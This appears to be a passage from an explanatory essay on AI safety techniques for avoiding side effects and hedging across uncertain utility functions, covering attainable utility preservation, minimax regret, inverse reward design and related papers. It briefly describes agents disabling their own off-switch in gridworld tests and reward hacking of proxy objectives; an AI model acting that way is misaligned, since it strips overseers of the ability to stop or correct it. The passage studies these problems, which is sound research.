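Even this doesn't cover every delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

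The later paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start. This is the baseline that made agents put the vase back on the belt. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an effect of the agent's action, but people want the agent to do only the first. No baseline can distinguish the two without some information about what people want.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An agent judged against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

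### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with auxiliary goals, which needn't resemble what people want. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of these goals:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

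Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i after the action. Suppose the agent could collect 10, 6 and 4 under three goals if it does nothing, and an action changes these to 10, 3 and 5. The absolute changes add up to 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 20, the total for doing nothing, and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.13, which is subtracted from the action's reward.

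The idea is that many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine, probably including the one the designer failed to write down. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough. They compared a version that could plan ahead with relative reachability and with an ordinary agent in five gridworlds:

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
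|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to someone | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to design choices and expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same choices. One of these choices was to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can do more than one that gets switched off, so penalising only losses doesn't discourage an agent from disabling the switch.

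Penalising gains also discourages improvements people want. A bridge gives a town many new options, so a planning system with this penalty would lose reward for building one. A large enough λ blocks even the assigned task. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent couldn't pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore changed its abilities as much as possible and earned 1 − λ in total, so with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

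*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which small disturbances can spread chaotically. The method needed only one auxiliary goal, which the researchers didn't choose by hand. According to NeurIPS's published review (2020), agents using it earned at least as much reward as ordinary agents and caused far fewer side effects.

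In a later note on his blog post about this work, Turner rejects its assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now thinks rewards shape what a network learns during training but don't necessarily become its goal. If so, a network trained with the penalty may learn to be careful in situations like those in training without learning to preserve options in general. This objection is weaker for an agent that calculates the penalty each time it plans.

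*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt Turner's penalty to such agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They compare each proposed action with a cautious default and adjust the penalty's strength according to the harm observed so far.

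### Fixing the omitted features or updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that a machine will drive omitted features to their minimum, also analysed two remedies.

One approach is to make the machine hold every omitted feature at its present level. Any gain in a suitably written score is then an equal gain in true value. In the town, which starts with 3 of each, housing would stop at 3.58, the most it can reach without harming the riverside. It is difficult, though, to get a machine to leave alone features that nobody has listed. Penalties on change are meant to do this, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

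The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. Without further conditions, this doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a machine could wreck the riverside for a tiny gain in housing before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, one that lowers a feature missing from the objective only when that frees resources for a feature included in it. People should then include the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This guarantees an improvement near the present state, as long as people can revise the objective before the machine moves too far.

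For example, once housing reaches 3.58, a little more housing uses 1.5 times as many resources as the same improvement to the riverside, so the town should switch to scoring the riverside. The true value then peaks at 6.64, when both are at 3.32. If nobody intervenes and the riverside reaches 3.58, housing will have fallen back to 3 and the true value to 6.58.

Combining the remedies works even better in theory. If the score always covers the features with the most and the least to gain per unit of resources, and the machine holds everything else fixed, the town eventually reaches the best possible state. The proofs assume that trade-offs are smooth, that returns don't increase, and that people can see the state of the world and judge what matters most in it. Features can also recover in the model, whereas a town that notices the loss of its 200-year-old trees can't bring them back by changing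 the score.

### Keeping several utility functions

Often the planner can't tell which of several utility functions is right. Suppose three candidates fit the residents' choices, with probabilities of 48%, 48% and 4%:

| Future | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −100 | 5.6 | −100 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.48 | 3 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

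A does better on average, and B does better in the worst case. If candidate 3 had a probability of 6% and the others 47% each, B would do better on average too. The residents' choices may not be enough to distinguish 4% from 6%, which is a reason to prefer a rule that doesn't use the probabilities.

But because the worst-case rule ignores probabilities, even a very unlikely candidate can block a change. Suppose the planner adds a fourth candidate, with a probability of one in a million, that gives A −100 and B −1. B's worst case is now −1, so the planner keeps the status quo, which always scores 0. Under this rule, the planner makes a change only if no candidate gives it a negative score. If the list of candidates is long enough, each change will probably get a negative score from at least one of them, and the planner will never do anything.

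A less cautious rule minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between a future's score and the best score available under the same candidate. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines the rule for sets of models that may differ in their rewards. With all four candidates, the largest possible regret is 103 for A, 7 for B and 10 for the status quo, so the planner picks B. The status quo does worse here because the rule counts missed opportunities as losses.

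Sometimes the best hedge is to choose randomly between options. Suppose one candidate utility function assigns 1 to a park and 0 to a library, and another does the reverse. Choosing either one outright could yield 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 0.5 under both functions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works through a case of this kind.

The planner also has to decide which candidates to include. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers every reward function that fits someone's behaviour. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the worst case is infinitely bad whatever the machine does. Averaging also needs a limit, and a probability for each function. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some ways of behaving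 more likely than others before anyone has observed anything. They propose starting from probabilities that don't favour any behaviour, then averaging over the functions that fit.

### Why the candidates need a common scale

Adding 110 to every score under candidate 3 doesn't change its ranking of the options. But A would then score 10 under all three candidates, and the worst-case rule would switch from B to A. Multiplying candidate 3's scores by 10 also leaves its ranking unchanged, but the average would switch from A to B. The planner therefore has to fix both a zero point and a unit before comparing candidates, and the residents' choices may not determine either. Armstrong faced the same problem in combining Ben's wishes for bacon and slimness.

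*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* solves it by reference to ordinary behaviour. The method considers every reward function that has a given correlation r with the written score, and rescales each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that behaviour. It then plans for the worst of them. If the true reward is among the candidates, it must improve by at least

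r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

where g is the gain in the score, in standard deviations, and χ² again measures how far the system has moved from ordinary behaviour. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, a χ² of 2 guarantees a gain of 0.2, while a χ² of 5 allows a loss of 0.4. The guarantee doesn't extend to situations that never arise in ordinary behaviour, where a candidate's rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

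To avoid excessive caution, the researchers also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. It did best when the worst case involved only those features, but did less well when they tested it with features missing from its list.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

Even when a designer writes down a single reward function, many candidates remain for what she actually wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with grass and dirt. Later the robot comes across lava, which she never considered, and it may drive straight in if it optimizes her function as written.

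Their robot treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants in the situations she had in mind. It assumes that

chance of writing a function ∝ exp(β × true reward that the function earns on the test maps)

so Alice probably wrote something that worked well on those maps. (Here β measures how good she is at writing reward functions.) Since they had no lava, every possible value for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Her function is therefore good evidence about grass and no evidence about lava.

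Uncertainty about the value of lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0, and driving across it saves 3 points. A robot that maximizes its average score will cross, because it gains 3 points on average. A robot that plans for the worst case will go around, because crossing could leave it with −7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava. When the robot could recognise each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still usually avoided lava if Alice had based her function on those numbers, but it did worse if she had based it on the output of a program that sorted squares into grass, dirt and target. The sorting step made it harder to find reward functions that matched the intended behaviour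 and to judge how uncertain to be about them.

They ran into the scale problem too. Of the zero points they tried, the best in their tests was the average of what the robot would have encountered on Alice's maps. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately for each square than for a whole route, because they worked from a sample of candidates, and a single candidate rarely captured the worst case for every type of ground at once.

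The robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask Alice about such cases.

### Avoiding ambiguous futures

Armstrong proposes similar caution about whole futures. He starts with a well-off person who says that if she were poor, she would save rather than spend. If she actually became poor, she might prefer to spend. Her preference might also depend on whether illness or a bad investment had made her poor, and a machine could influence which of these happened. Neither her present view nor her future one is clearly right to use.

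In some futures this ambiguity could hide an enormous loss. Armstrong's example is a world in which imperfect computer copies have replaced people. The copies resemble the originals, but everything people value about human life might be gone. He suggests that a machine can avoid such a world without working out whether human preferences apply to it. The machine could still allow unfamiliar futures that aren't ambiguous, which might include one with spaceships and today's morality.

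Armstrong gives no formula for ambiguity, and the obvious formulas lead to different choices. If we measure ambiguity by how far apart the candidates' scores are, a machine would reject a future that scores 50, 20 and 5, although it scores higher than B under every candidate. If we count only disagreements that involve a severe loss under some candidate, the rule becomes much like planning for the worst case, and without a severity threshold it will be just as prone to paralysis. Avoiding ambiguity also requires an unambiguous alternative, which may not exist if other people are already making the copies.

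### When every candidate is wrong in the same way

Suppose none of the three candidates includes the old trees by the river, and a plan to replace the trees with flats scores 9, 8 and 8. Its worst case is 8, far better than B's 3, and the regret rule would choose it too. The plan doesn't look ambiguous, because the candidates nearly agree. Adding more candidates won't help if they also leave out the trees.

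Inverse reward design does better if the trees were absent from the situations the designer considered, since it then treats their value as unknown. But if the trees were there and her function led the robot to cut them down, the robot would take this as evidence that she didn't mind. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection in their 2018 paper, noting that the method assumes the written function is right for the training environment.

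A penalty on change can protect the trees even if no candidate utility function values them, because felling them removes every future in which they still stand. But the system must be able to represent the trees, and the penalty must outweigh the value of the flats.

A side-effect penalty does little to protect against a mistake about everyday life that all the candidate utility functions share. If they all assign high utility to Tom's evening cigarette when he doesn't actually want it, a machine that brings him one will score well under all of them. It will also incur almost no penalty, because he would have smoked anyway.
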